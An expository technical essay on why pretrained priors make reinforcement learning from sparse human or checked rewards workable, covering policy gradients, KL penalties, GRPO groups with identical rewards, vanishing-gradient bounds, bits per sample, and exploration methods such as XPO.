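# Pretraining as the source of exploration in reinforcement learning from sparse human feedback

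## The claim and the terms it rests on

Reinforcement learning methods train a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that earned more of it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from people, who usually pick the best of two or more outputs. Chatbot developers use RLHF to turn a network that only continues text into one that answers questions helpfully. Researchers have also tried it on simulated robots and video games, with much less consistent results.

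On text, a few thousand human judgements can be enough. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) started from GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, and collected 5,000 comparisons. In each one, a person chose the best of four short continuations of a book passage. Human judges preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time when the goal was positive sentiment, and 86% of the time when it was vivid physical description. Training on four times as many comparisons brought no visible gain.

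In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues gave game-playing agents a similar amount of feedback, up to 6,800 comparisons between short clips of the agents' own play. Without human demonstrations to start from, the agents made no progress in two of the nine games, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The comparisons in those runs came from a program that used the game's hidden score, so careless judging cannot explain the failures.

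The method can still work from random starting weights, though. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots with no pretraining or demonstrations. With 700 comparisons per task, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward, and 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time, taught a one-legged robot to do backflips. The puzzle is therefore why the method fails for some networks that start from random weights. The usual answer is that GPT-2 already wrote sensible prose, some of it cheerful, before anyone judged it, whereas a random player of Montezuma's Revenge almost never does anything worth preferring.

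### Policies, samples and updates

A policy is the learner seen as a rule that gives each possible action a probability. A language model is a policy whose actions are tokens, the words and pieces of words into which it divides text. Lambert, in *Lecture 1*, describes the basic operation: the model predicts the next token from the tokens so far, and repeating this step produces a whole response. The probability of a response $y$ of $T$ tokens to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product,

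$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. To sample a response, the computer draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it, and draws again.

GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and the continuations in Ziegler and colleagues' style tasks were 24 tokens long, so there are about $10^{113}$ possible continuations. A network with random weights spreads its probability thinly over them, and practically everything it samples is gibberish. Next-token pretraining changes this before any reward exists. It adjusts the weights on a very large body of text so that the network gives more probability to the token that actually came next. This produces the base model, and the probabilities it gives to possible responses are the pretrained prior.

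Reinforcement learning then moves those probabilities. The common methods for language models are policy-gradient methods, and Lambert, in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reduces them to one line. Written for a whole response, it is

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \Psi \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

The gradient term is the direction to change the weights to make the sampled response $y$ more likely. The number $\Psi$ measures how good the response was, often as its reward minus the average reward of other samples for the same prompt. The update makes the response more likely if $\Psi$ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

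Only responses that the policy has sampled enter this formula, so an unsampled response contributes nothing, however high its reward would have been. The policy therefore needs to explore, which means trying behaviours whose reward is not yet known. However, all responses share the same weights, so strengthening one can also strengthen similar responses that were never sampled. How far this effect extends is a large part of the dispute about what reinforcement learning can add to a base model.

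### The standard training sequence

Lambert treats a recipe usually cited to OpenAI's InstructGPT as the foundation of the field. It adds three stages after pretraining. First, a supervised warm start trains the base model on roughly 10,000 demonstrations of good answers. People then compare pairs of sampled responses to about 100,000 prompts, and these comparisons are used to train a reward model. Finally, reinforcement learning trains the model on another set of prompts, using scores from the reward model.

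The reward model is itself a neural network. It gives each response a score $r$, and its training assumes that the gap between two scores determines how likely a person is to prefer one response to the other:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}.$$

The network predicts an even split when two responses have equal scores, and predicts that people will choose the higher-scoring response about 88% of the time when the gap is 2. Training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the recorded choices. It can then score responses that nobody has read.

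The reinforcement learning stage does not simply maximise this score. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),$$

where the second term, the KL penalty, grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of a frozen reference model, usually the model as it stood before this stage. The constant $\beta$ sets the price of moving. For a single response the charge is $\beta \log(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, so a policy that raises a response from one chance in a million to one in two pays about $13\beta$ each time it produces it. A large enough reward can cover that. The greater obstacle is that the policy would need about a million samples to come across the response once.

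The penalty also makes the base model part of the goal. In the experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, people judged only the style of a continuation, and the penalty was meant to keep it coherent and on topic. GPT-2 did not have to learn from the 5,000 comparisons how to write English, or even that it should. Lambert notes that many recent systems trained on mathematics and code drop the penalty. In those systems, the prior affects training only through the starting point.

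Pretraining also affects the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues built theirs from the same language model as the policy, because a network has to understand language to judge it. They suggest that the style tasks may have needed so little data because pretrained networks can learn to recognise sentiment from very few labelled examples. If so, the small label count is partly due to the reward model's pretraining, and that part is little evidence about exploration. An experiment that pretrains both networks, or neither, cannot separate the two effects.

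### Three senses of "sparse"

Writers on this subject call human feedback sparse for three different reasons, and pretraining bears on each of them differently.

Feedback can be sparse because the reward comes late. The policy produces a long string of tokens and gets a single number at the end, with no indication of which tokens earned it. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a conversation over several turns can easily involve more than 10,000 actions, compared with 250 to 3,000 in the well-known game-playing systems. A discussion of the Go program AlphaGo on the Dwarkesh Podcast put the figure for current language models at more than 100,000 tokens per attempt. Late reward makes learning slow and noisy, but the policy can still learn as long as some attempts score better than others.

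Human labels can also be scarce. Christiano and colleagues collected feedback on less than 1% of their agents' interactions with the environment. In Ziegler and colleagues' style experiments, people read at most 20,000 continuations (5,000 comparisons of four), while reinforcement learning used two million. A reward model relieves this shortage by turning a small set of judgements into a score for every sample.

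The remaining sense is that only a tiny share of the possible responses earns any reward. *Hints, Critics, and Teachers* (2026) reports a case in which a small model that reads images and text was trained on hard mathematics problems. The model generated a group of several answers to each problem, and between 85% and 97% of these groups contained no correct answer. Whether reward is rare in this sense depends on the policy as much as on the task, because a response that is one in a billion for a random network may be one in ten for a pretrained one.

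A reward model does not help with rare reward, because it only scores what the policy produces and cannot make the policy produce anything better. Rare reward also damages the reward model, because the comparisons that train it come from the policy's own behaviour. Ibarz and colleagues argue that when an agent explores at random, its clips vary so little that a person comparing them can give little useful feedback. Christiano and colleagues met a mild form of this in games where points are scarce. Two clips often both scored zero, and their simulated judge could only call a tie. These ties still carried information because they never made up most of the data.

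The 2018 failures therefore involved both few labels and rare reward. The shortage of labels was probably the smaller problem, since GPT-2 learned its new style from fewer comparisons than the Atari agents received.

### The claim about priors

The best-known statement of the usual answer is Shunyu Yao's essay *The Second Half* (2025). Yao writes that reinforcement learning has three components: an algorithm, an environment, and priors, meaning what the agent knows before training begins. For decades researchers worked mostly on algorithms. OpenAI then focused on environments, hoping to turn the whole digital world into a game that an agent could learn to play. It mastered the video game Dota and trained a robotic hand, but it never came close to an agent that could use a computer or browse the web, and agents trained in one domain did not transfer to another. In Yao's account, it became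 clear only after GPT-2 and GPT-3 that "the missing piece is priors". He suggests that the algorithm may even be the most trivial part.

Yao uses a thought experiment to argue why priors matter so much. An agent must pick one of two boxes, one of which holds a million dollars, so a random choice is worth $500,000 on average. Adding infinitely many empty boxes reduces that value to zero. Letting an agent think in words before it acts adds empty boxes, since there are endlessly many useless thoughts. Yao proposes that a pretrained model can handle the extra choices because similar ones appeared throughout its training text, which gives it some idea of which boxes are worth opening. He offers this as intuition and apologises for not explaining it fully.

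Yao also describes a case that limits the claim. In 2019 he built CALM, a GPT-2-based agent for text adventure games. It needed millions of steps of reinforcement learning to improve at a single game, and what it learned did not transfer to new games. He attributes this to how much such games differ from ordinary internet text. How good a prior is therefore depends on the task, so "pretrained" is not a sufficient description of a policy.

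"Priors were missing" bundles together at least three claims, and evidence for one can leave the others untouched.

- The prior is necessary: without pretraining or demonstrations, reinforcement learning from this kind of feedback fails. Christiano and colleagues' robots already refute the unrestricted version, so the claim has to be about tasks where random behaviour almost never earns a reward.
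- The prior is sufficient: given a good base model, a modest amount of feedback and an ordinary algorithm will do the rest. CALM is one warning against this. Another is that Ziegler and colleagues' summarising models, trained on 60,000 comparisons, mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the source.
- The prior sets a ceiling: reinforcement learning can only make more frequent what the base model already does, and adds nothing new.

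The ceiling claim is the most disputed. Clay and colleagues report that some researchers hold that reinforcement learning only raises the probability of correct behaviours already present in the base model. They themselves think the limit comes from rare, all-or-nothing rewards, and that a reward which gives credit for partial progress can teach a model things it almost never did before. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) is based on the premise that current training may explore too little, and that a pretrained model's knowledge could direct a deliberate search for new behaviour. On that view, a ceiling, where one appears, could result from current methods.

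### Checked answers and human judgements

Much of the recent evidence on these claims comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program, rather than a human judge, checks the answer. In Lambert's example, a model is asked for the sum of all primes below 20. The checker extracts the final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. For code, the checker runs the submitted function on cases with known outputs. No such test exists for a request to explain opportunity cost, where a judge has to weigh clarity, accuracy and completeness.

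Researchers have good reasons to prefer the checked setting. A checker costs almost nothing per answer and applies the same standard every time, so an experimenter can draw thousands of samples and measure how often a base model succeeds before training starts. Human judgement is much less consistent. When Ziegler and colleagues picked the best of four continuations for sentiment, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, against 25% for blind guessing, and with their hired labellers only 38% of the time. Commercial interest also favoured the checked setting after OpenAI's o1 and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 showed what checked rewards could do for reasoning. Lambert adds that several sources indicate this training became viable only with leading models from about 2024 onwards, as if the base model had to reach a certain level first.

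The two kinds of reward differ when every sample is bad. An all-or-nothing checker gives eight wrong answers eight zeros, so the policy gradient doesn't favor any of them. A person can still say which of two failures is less bad. In the racing game Enduro, an agent exploring at random rarely passes another car, but the human judges in Christiano and colleagues' experiments rewarded any progress towards passing one. The agent trained on their judgements beat the same kind of agent trained on the game's real score.

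Work on language models suggests the same. *Varying Shades of Wrong* (2024) builds preference data entirely from incorrect answers by asking a language model to pick the less wrong of two or to grade each from 0 to 5. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports a more surprising result, using pairs of responses in which even the better one came from a model weaker than the one being trained. Imitating the better responses made the stronger model worse, but training it on the contrast within each pair improved its performance across a range of benchmarks. The training on contrasts used direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model.

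These results suggest that rare success is less of an obstacle when learning from human feedback than from checked answers, but they do not remove the need for a prior. All the responses in the language experiments came from pretrained models, and were fluent and on topic even when wrong. People would have little basis for ranking two strings of random tokens. Unlike a checker, a reward model trained on human feedback gives almost any two samples different scores, so the policy always receives a direction in which to move, even in regions where the reward model has seen no human judgements and its scores may mean nothing. A failed run on a reward model can therefore move the policy far in the wrong direction, whereas a failed run on checked answers tends to leave it little changed.

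## How much signal a sparse reward gives at different success rates

When a checker marks every sampled answer wrong, the policy has almost nothing to learn from. How often this happens depends on the success rate, the probability that one sample earns the reward. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a prompt has exactly one correct answer, which is ten tokens long. That answer earns a reward of 1, and every other answer earns 0.

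A network that gives every token the same probability produces this answer with probability $(1/50{,}000)^{10}$, or about $10^{-47}$. At a billion samples a second, it would take about $3 \times 10^{30}$ years on average to produce it once. A model that gives each right token a probability of 0.8 succeeds with probability $0.8^{10}$, or about 11% of the time. At 0.5 per token, the success rate is about one in a thousand. At 0.25, the model would need about a million samples on average to succeed once, even though it has learned enough to give each right token 12,500 times the probability that the first network does.

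Real tasks are usually easier, because a question can have many acceptable answers and the success rate is the sum of their probabilities. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) shows that several common algorithms work by increasing this sum, but differ in how strongly they do so when it is small.

### Groups in which every answer scores the same

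Many current systems use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to the same prompt and compares their rewards. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, uses groups of 16. The number $\Psi$ that scales the update for response $i$ is

$$\Psi_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}.$$

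If one answer in the group is right, it gets about +3.9 and each of the 15 wrong ones gets about −0.26. If all 16 rewards are equal, the numerator is zero for every response, and the group produces no update. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.)

The chance that a group of 16 attempts contains at least one success is $1-(1-p)^{16}$, where $p$ is the success rate. This is 81% when $p$ is 0.1, 1.6% when it is 0.001, and 0.0016% when it is one in a million. In the last case, only about one group in 62,500 gives the policy any signal to learn from.

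Groups in which every answer is right also give no update, so a group of size $G$ gives none with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, logged 800 groups of four while training a nine-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics. All four rewards were equal in 69% of the groups, and in most of those every answer was wrong. The average success rate can understate how many groups give no update. In a separate measurement with groups of two, the average was 32.5%, which would leave 56% of groups without an update if all problems were equally hard. The measured figure was 90%, because the model got no right answers on 57.5% of the problems and only right answers on another 22.5%.

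*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested training exclusively on mathematics problems that a small model had solved in either all or none of 512 attempts. On these 190 problems, the reward signal vanished, and the KL penalty, which only keeps the policy close to its reference model, dominated the updates.

One remedy is to keep sampling until every group in the batch contains both right and wrong answers. When *DAPO* added this step to its other changes, the model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 42 to 50. The step avoids wasted updates, but rare successes still take many samples to find. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates that a policy with a 10% success rate needs about 10.11 samples on average to produce both a success and a failure. The same reasoning gives about 1,000 samples for a success rate of one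 in 1,000, and about a million for one in a million.

Even a lucky success may change the policy only slightly. GRPO, like PPO, stops raising a token's probability once it has risen by a set fraction, usually 20%, within one round of updates. *DAPO* points out that this limit doesn't restrict a token with probability 0.9, but keeps a token at 0.01 from rising past about 0.012. At that pace, the less likely token would need more than 20 rounds to reach 0.5, with a new success in each round.

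The update is zero when all rewards in a group are equal because responses are judged only against one another. Nie and colleagues also tried a fixed reference, giving +1 to every right answer and −1 to every wrong one. Training then makes every answer in an all-wrong group less likely. With groups of four, accuracy rose from 25.5% to 73.8%, compared with 28.4% under the group comparison. With groups of eight, the group comparison reached 81.7%, as expected if groups with equal rewards had caused its low accuracy.

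Lowering the probability of wrong answers helps when a fair share of the freed probability goes to right ones. In the ten-token example, when a random network lowers the probability of one wrong string, the freed probability can go to about $10^{47}$ other wrong strings. Nie and colleagues likewise found the largest gains in models that were moderately weak but above a minimum level of ability.

### Slow progress even with exact gradients

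A low success rate would slow learning even if bad luck in sampling were removed by using the exact average update over infinitely many samples. Let one adjustable number $\theta$ control the probability of the rewarded response through the sigmoid function, $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, which turns any number into a probability. The slope of this curve is $dp/d\theta = p(1-p)$, so when $p$ is near zero, changing $\theta$ hardly changes $p$.

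Reinforcement learning maximises the expected reward, which here is simply $p$. If $\theta$ follows the gradient, it changes at the rate $p(1-p)$, and therefore

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \frac{dp}{d\theta}\cdot\frac{d\theta}{dt} = p^2(1-p)^2.$$

Supervised learning from a demonstration of the right answer maximises $\log p$ instead. The gradient of $\log p$ with respect to $\theta$ is $1-p$, which gives

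$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p(1-p)^2.$$

The two rates differ by one factor of $p$. Integrating them gives the time needed to go from a starting rate $p_0$ to one half:

$$T_{\text{reward}} = \frac{1}{p_0} - \frac{1}{1-p_0} + 2\ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}, \qquad T_{\text{supervised}} = 2 - \frac{1}{1-p_0} + \ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}.$$

Starting from a success rate of $p_0 = 0.001$, learning from reward takes about 1,013 units of time, while supervised learning takes about 8. When $p_0$ is small, the time grows like $1/p_0$ for reward but only like $\log(1/p_0)$ for supervised learning.

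GRPO falls in between. Davis and Recht show that dividing by the standard deviation makes the algorithm maximise something close to $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of $p$. This multiplies the gradient by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so the time in the one-number model grows like $2/\sqrt{p_0}$. The unit of time depends on the learning rate, so only the ratios between times in this table matter.

| Starting success rate | Plain reward | GRPO | Supervised |
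|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.001 | 1,013 | 63 | 8 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 15 |
| $10^{-47}$ | $10^{47}$ | $6\times10^{23}$ | 109 |

The extra factor of $p$ arises because a response contributes to the reward gradient only as often as the policy samples it, whereas a demonstration supplies the right answer every time. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to recover the faster rate without demonstrations. It proves that the gradient of $\log p$ is the average gradient over successful samples alone, so its algorithm divides by the number of successes instead of the number of samples. If no sample succeeds, the update is still zero. With $N$ samples, the change in divisor multiplies the average update by $(1-(1-p)^N)/p$, which is at most $N$. At a success rate of one in a million, 16 samples give a factor of about 16, but matching supervised learning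 would take a factor of a million.

The same work compared the methods on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The classifier earned a reward for naming the right category, which a random guess does about once in a thousand tries. Plain reinforcement learning made no meaningful progress, even with very many samples per image. Ordinary supervised training improved steadily, and the modified algorithm nearly matched it with enough samples.

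Davis and Recht are less convinced that the choice matters. They see no reason to prefer $\log p$ or GRPO's function over $p$ itself, since a flexible enough policy reaches the same optimum under all three, though they allow that the path to it may differ. When the starting success rate is low, the difference in speed can decide whether a run makes progress within its budget. They maintain that if neither the base model nor the engineer can produce correct answers, no version of policy gradient will make progress.

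The one-number model leaves out the effect of sharing weights across prompts. Learning to answer easier prompts can raise $p$ on a hard prompt before the policy has ever solved it.

### When rewards hardly vary

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a more general result, which covers graded rewards as well as pass or fail. If $V(x)$ is the policy's average reward on prompt $x$, then

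$$\|\nabla_\theta V(x)\| \;\le\; 6\,L\,\gamma\;\mathrm{STD}\big[r(x,y)\big]^{2/3}.$$

Here $L$ is the length of the output in tokens, $\gamma$ measures how sensitive the network's token scores are to changes in its weights, and STD is the standard deviation of the reward across the policy's own samples. In the ten-token example with a success rate of one in a million, the standard deviation is about 0.001 and the last factor is about 0.01. The true gradient can be far smaller than this limit.

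The bound depends on how much the rewards vary, not on how high they are. A policy whose responses all score 0.6 learns no more than one whose responses all score zero. The bound also applies to the exact gradient, so drawing more samples does not remove the limit.

Razin and colleagues then looked for the effect in seven text-generation datasets, using GPT-2 and another small pretrained model. In three of the seven, many prompts had low average rewards that barely varied between samples. The task in one of these datasets is to answer questions about stories, and in another it is to describe a table in one sentence. The pretrained model often just continued the input text instead of doing the task, so nearly all its outputs got the same low reward. Reinforcement learning changed the reward least on such prompts. On the story questions, the correlation between the initial spread of rewards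 and the later change in reward was 0.48 for reinforcement learning and 0.05 for supervised training. A dataset of film reviews did not have this problem, which is consistent with how easily Ziegler and colleagues taught GPT-2 to write cheerfully.

Poor sampling could also have produced that pattern, so the same researchers ran experiments that ruled it out. They used classification tasks with few enough labels to calculate the exact gradient. During pretraining, each example had several randomly chosen correct labels. During the second stage, only one label earned a reward, and for some examples that label was not one of the correct ones from pretraining. Even with exact gradients, reinforcement learning failed to reach a high reward on those examples in a reasonable time, while supervised learning reached one quickly.

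They also proved, for a simple linear model, that the time reinforcement learning needs grows at least as fast as $1/\mathrm{STD}^2$, while supervised learning needs at most about $\ln(1/\mathrm{STD})$. For a pass-or-fail reward, $\mathrm{STD}^2$ is proportional to $p(1-p)$, so the gap is the same as the one between $1/p$ and $\log(1/p)$ in the one-number model. On the text datasets, a short supervised warm start helped, but a higher learning rate and added randomness did not. None of these experiments used a reward model trained on human judgements.

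Reward models are usually judged by their accuracy, the share of response pairs they rank correctly, but accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. A reward model could rank every pair correctly while giving nearly the same score to everything the policy is likely to write, and the policy would then learn very slowly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that as the variance of the reward shrinks, the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as that variance to the power $-1/3$.

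To test this, the researchers trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters against several reward models, using a separate high-quality reward model in place of human judges. They made one reward model perfectly accurate but flat by squeezing the judge's own scores closer together, so that its variance on the policy's outputs was only 0.11. Another ranked only 66% of pairs of those outputs correctly but had a variance of 0.63. Training on the perfectly accurate model raised the judge's score significantly more slowly than training on the less accurate ones. For the first couple of epochs, training on one of the imperfect models even worked better than training on the judge's scores directly.

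The flat model was an artificial construction, and accuracy still matters in longer runs, where policies trained on inaccurate reward models can start to do worse by the judge's standard. Reward variance depends on both the reward model and the policy, so the same reward model can separate one policy's outputs well and another's hardly at all. Even a high-variance reward does not remove the need for a prior. In the paper's example of fast learning, the upper limit on learning time is inversely proportional to the initial probability of a good response.

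### Bits per sample

Information theory offers another way to measure the shortage. A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A pass-or-fail result carries on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits, which is at most 1, when $p$ is one half. A label that shows the right answer carries $-\log_2 p$ bits. At a success rate of 0.1, a pass or fail is worth 0.47 bits and a label 3.3. At one in a million, the result is worth about 0.00002 bits and the label 20. For the random network, the ten-token answer is worth 156 bits as a label and practically nothing as a target to hit by chance.

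A policy that starts with a very low success rate gets little information from each result for most of its improvement. Raising the rate from one in a million to one in ten takes five tenfold increases, and during the first four, each result carries at most about 0.08 bits on average.

Toby Ord's essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) also accounts for the length of each attempt. Ord estimates that a token of pretraining text supplies up to 16 bits early in training and about 3 bits for most of it. A reasoning model may write more than 10,000 tokens before it receives a single pass or fail, which comes to less than 0.0001 bits per token. For tasks that take a million tokens, the figure is a hundred times lower. He estimates that RL provides between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training than pretraining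 does.

Ord notes that these are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that it may learn much less from either source. Scores for partial success could raise the limit for reinforcement learning. He also notes that much of the text on the internet has little value, while knowing whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always useful. His best guess is that reinforcement learning can still teach a narrow skill in great depth, but that it will lack breadth.

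The count is hard to reconcile with how quickly some runs improve. In Nie and colleagues' experiments, the fixed-reference method raised accuracy from 25.5% to 73.8% in 200 updates. If those runs sampled as many groups as the run with a published log, they used about 3,200 pass-or-fail results, which contain at most 400 bytes of information.

A plausible explanation is that the reward provides few bits but they all concern the task, and that the base model was already close. Most of the information in a page of text is about word choice, names and incidental facts, and has little to do with whether an answer is right, which is all a pass-or-fail result measures. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) similarly argues that $k$ pass-or-fail results on a prompt carry at most $k$ bits, but that the reward cleanly separates this signal from the noise in the sampled text. In supervised training,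 the model has to learn many bits, only some of which matter for the task. The paper offers this as a hypothesis for why reinforcement learning works better than supervised training when only a few parameters can change.

In the ten-token example, the number of samples needed depends heavily on the model's initial success rate. A model with a success rate of 0.1 needs 3.3 bits to reach certainty and gains 0.47 bits per sample, so about seven samples could in principle carry enough information. A model with a success rate of one in a million needs 20 bits, only six times as many, but each sample provides so little information that the model needs about 900,000 samples. Pretraining therefore reduces the number of bits needed and makes each sample more informative. The argument that few bits are enough also implies that this kind of reward could not teach a random network to write English.

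### What one human comparison can carry

A comparison between two responses has two possible outcomes, so it also carries at most one bit. Human inconsistency reduces this. Suppose each response is equally likely beforehand to be the better one, and people choose according to the formula used to train reward models. If the scores differ by 2, their choice carries about 0.47 bits. If the scores differ by 0.1, it carries about 0.002 bits, and if they are equal, it carries none.

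This calculation uses the difference between the two samples and does not include the success rate. Reward variance also measures this difference. Razin and colleagues point out that it equals half the average squared gap between the scores of two independent samples. Human feedback can work where a checker fails because it depends on differences between samples rather than on the success rate.

Suppose a person compares pairs of attempts at the ten-token answer by how many tokens are right and in the right place. For the model that gets each token right with probability 0.25, if a mistake does not affect later tokens, only about one answer in a million is fully correct. But in about four pairs out of five, one answer has more right tokens than the other, so most comparisons provide a training signal.

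The random network does much worse. Only about one of its samples in 5,000 contains even a single right token, so about one pair in 2,500 gives the judge a reason to prefer one sample. A set of 5,000 comparisons, the number Ziegler and colleagues collected, would include about two such pairs, and in each the judge would have to notice one correct token among nine random ones. Such a pair is still far more likely than a complete correct answer, which has a probability of $10^{-47}$. A perfect judge could in theory make progress given enough comparisons, but a few thousand human judgements would not be enough.

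In Ziegler and colleagues' experiments, people chose the best of four continuations. Each choice provides at most two bits of information, so all 5,000 choices provided at most 10,000 bits. By Ord's estimate of 3 bits per token, a model gets as much from about 3,300 tokens of ordinary text, or a few pages. The reward model's scores for new samples added no information about what the judges wanted. Everything else the reward model and the policy needed had to come from pretraining.

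Random behaviour can vary more in quality than random text. The simulated robots that Christiano and colleagues trained from scratch presumably moved a little further in some early clips than in others, and a person can see that difference even if the robot hasn't succeeded at anything. Human comparisons of the clips could therefore be informative from the start, without any prior.

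## What has been proved about responses the base model rarely gives

An answer that the base model gives once in a million samples is hard to find by sampling. Whether the training objective favours such an answer is a separate matter, and a short calculation settles it. For a fixed reward $r$ and penalty constant $\beta$, the policy that maximises expected reward minus the KL penalty is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y'}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y')/\beta}.$$

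The objective for any policy $\pi$ equals $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The policy does not affect $Z$, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the only policy that maximizes the objective.

The best policy is therefore the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescaled. Suppose one response earns a reward of 1, all others earn 0, and the reference model gives the rewarded response with probability $p$. The best policy gives it with probability

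$$p^*=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{1-p+p\,e^{1/\beta}}.$$

For $p=10^{-6}$, this is about 2% at $\beta=0.1$, one half near $\beta=0.072$, and 99.8% at $\beta=0.05$. At the lowest of these penalties, the optimum almost always gives a response that would take about a million samples from the reference model to find. The optimum rules out only responses whose probability under the reference model is exactly zero, and the usual language models never assign exactly zero. The KL penalty alone therefore sets no fixed limit on how probable a rare response can become, and the difficulty is getting from the reference model to the optimum.

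### Why ordinary sampling can miss a better response

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, proved that a common training method can miss the optimum even when only two responses are possible. The method is an online version of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses the formula above in reverse. Solving it for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)-r(x,y')=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'\mid x)}.$$

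Every policy thus implies a difference in reward between any two responses, so DPO can fit the policy directly to human comparisons. In each round, online DPO samples two responses from the current policy, collects a comparison of them, and refits the policy to all the comparisons so far.

In the proof, the reference model almost never gives the better of two responses. If $\beta$ is below about 0.087, there is a fixed chance that every policy from the first $\tfrac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds falls at least 1/8 short of the best possible value of the objective. At $\beta=0.01$, that is about 134,000 comparisons. A person who saw both responses would need only a few comparisons to establish which is better, but the policy keeps producing two copies of the one the reference model usually gives.

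Xie and colleagues' remedy, XPO, adds one term to the DPO loss. In each round, XPO samples one response from the current policy and another, $\tilde y$, from the reference model. The new term penalises the policy for giving high probability to the reference model's responses. By the formula for the optimum,

$$\beta\log\pi(\tilde y\mid x)=\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tilde y\mid x)+r(x,\tilde y)-\beta\log Z(x),$$

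and $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the best value of the objective that any policy could reach if $r$ were the true reward. Lowering the probability of ordinary responses therefore amounts to assuming that something much better exists. The comparison data limit this optimism, because the implied rewards still have to fit the recorded judgements. If the policy tries a supposedly better response and people dislike it, the next fit drops that guess.

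Xie and colleagues proved that the number of comparisons XPO needs does not depend on how well the initial model covers good responses. The proof does not establish how much computation is needed to minimise XPO's loss. In a preliminary experiment, XPO matched versions of DPO without XPO's added term while using significantly less preference data.

### Judgements and samples as separate costs

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, count two costs separately: the number of responses that someone has to judge, and the number that the algorithm has to sample. They study policies of the form

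$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\langle\theta,\phi(x,y)\rangle/\beta},$$

where $\phi(x,y)$ is a list of $d$ numbers, called features, that describes a response, and $\theta$ holds $d$ adjustable weights. This is roughly what remains of a language model when training freezes every layer but the last.

Their measure of the base model is the coverage coefficient,

$$C_{\mathrm{cov}}=\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

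which is the largest factor by which the optimum raises any response. A large coefficient means poor coverage. In the one-in-a-million example, it is about 998,000 at $\beta=0.05$. At $\beta=0.1$ it is only about 21,600, because the optimum itself rarely gives the response. If rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, the coefficient never exceeds $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$.

Foster and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of samples must be at least of the order of

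$$\min\{C_{\mathrm{cov}},\;e^{R_{\max}/\beta}\}.$$

The bound applies to any algorithm that can only sample from the model, unless it gets feedback on a sizeable share of all possible responses. The proof uses a problem in which one high-reward response is hidden among many. A policy gives that response a reasonable probability only if its weights $\theta$ point in almost exactly the right direction. An algorithm can search through directions, which takes time exponential in $d$, or draw about $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ samples from the base model to find the response.

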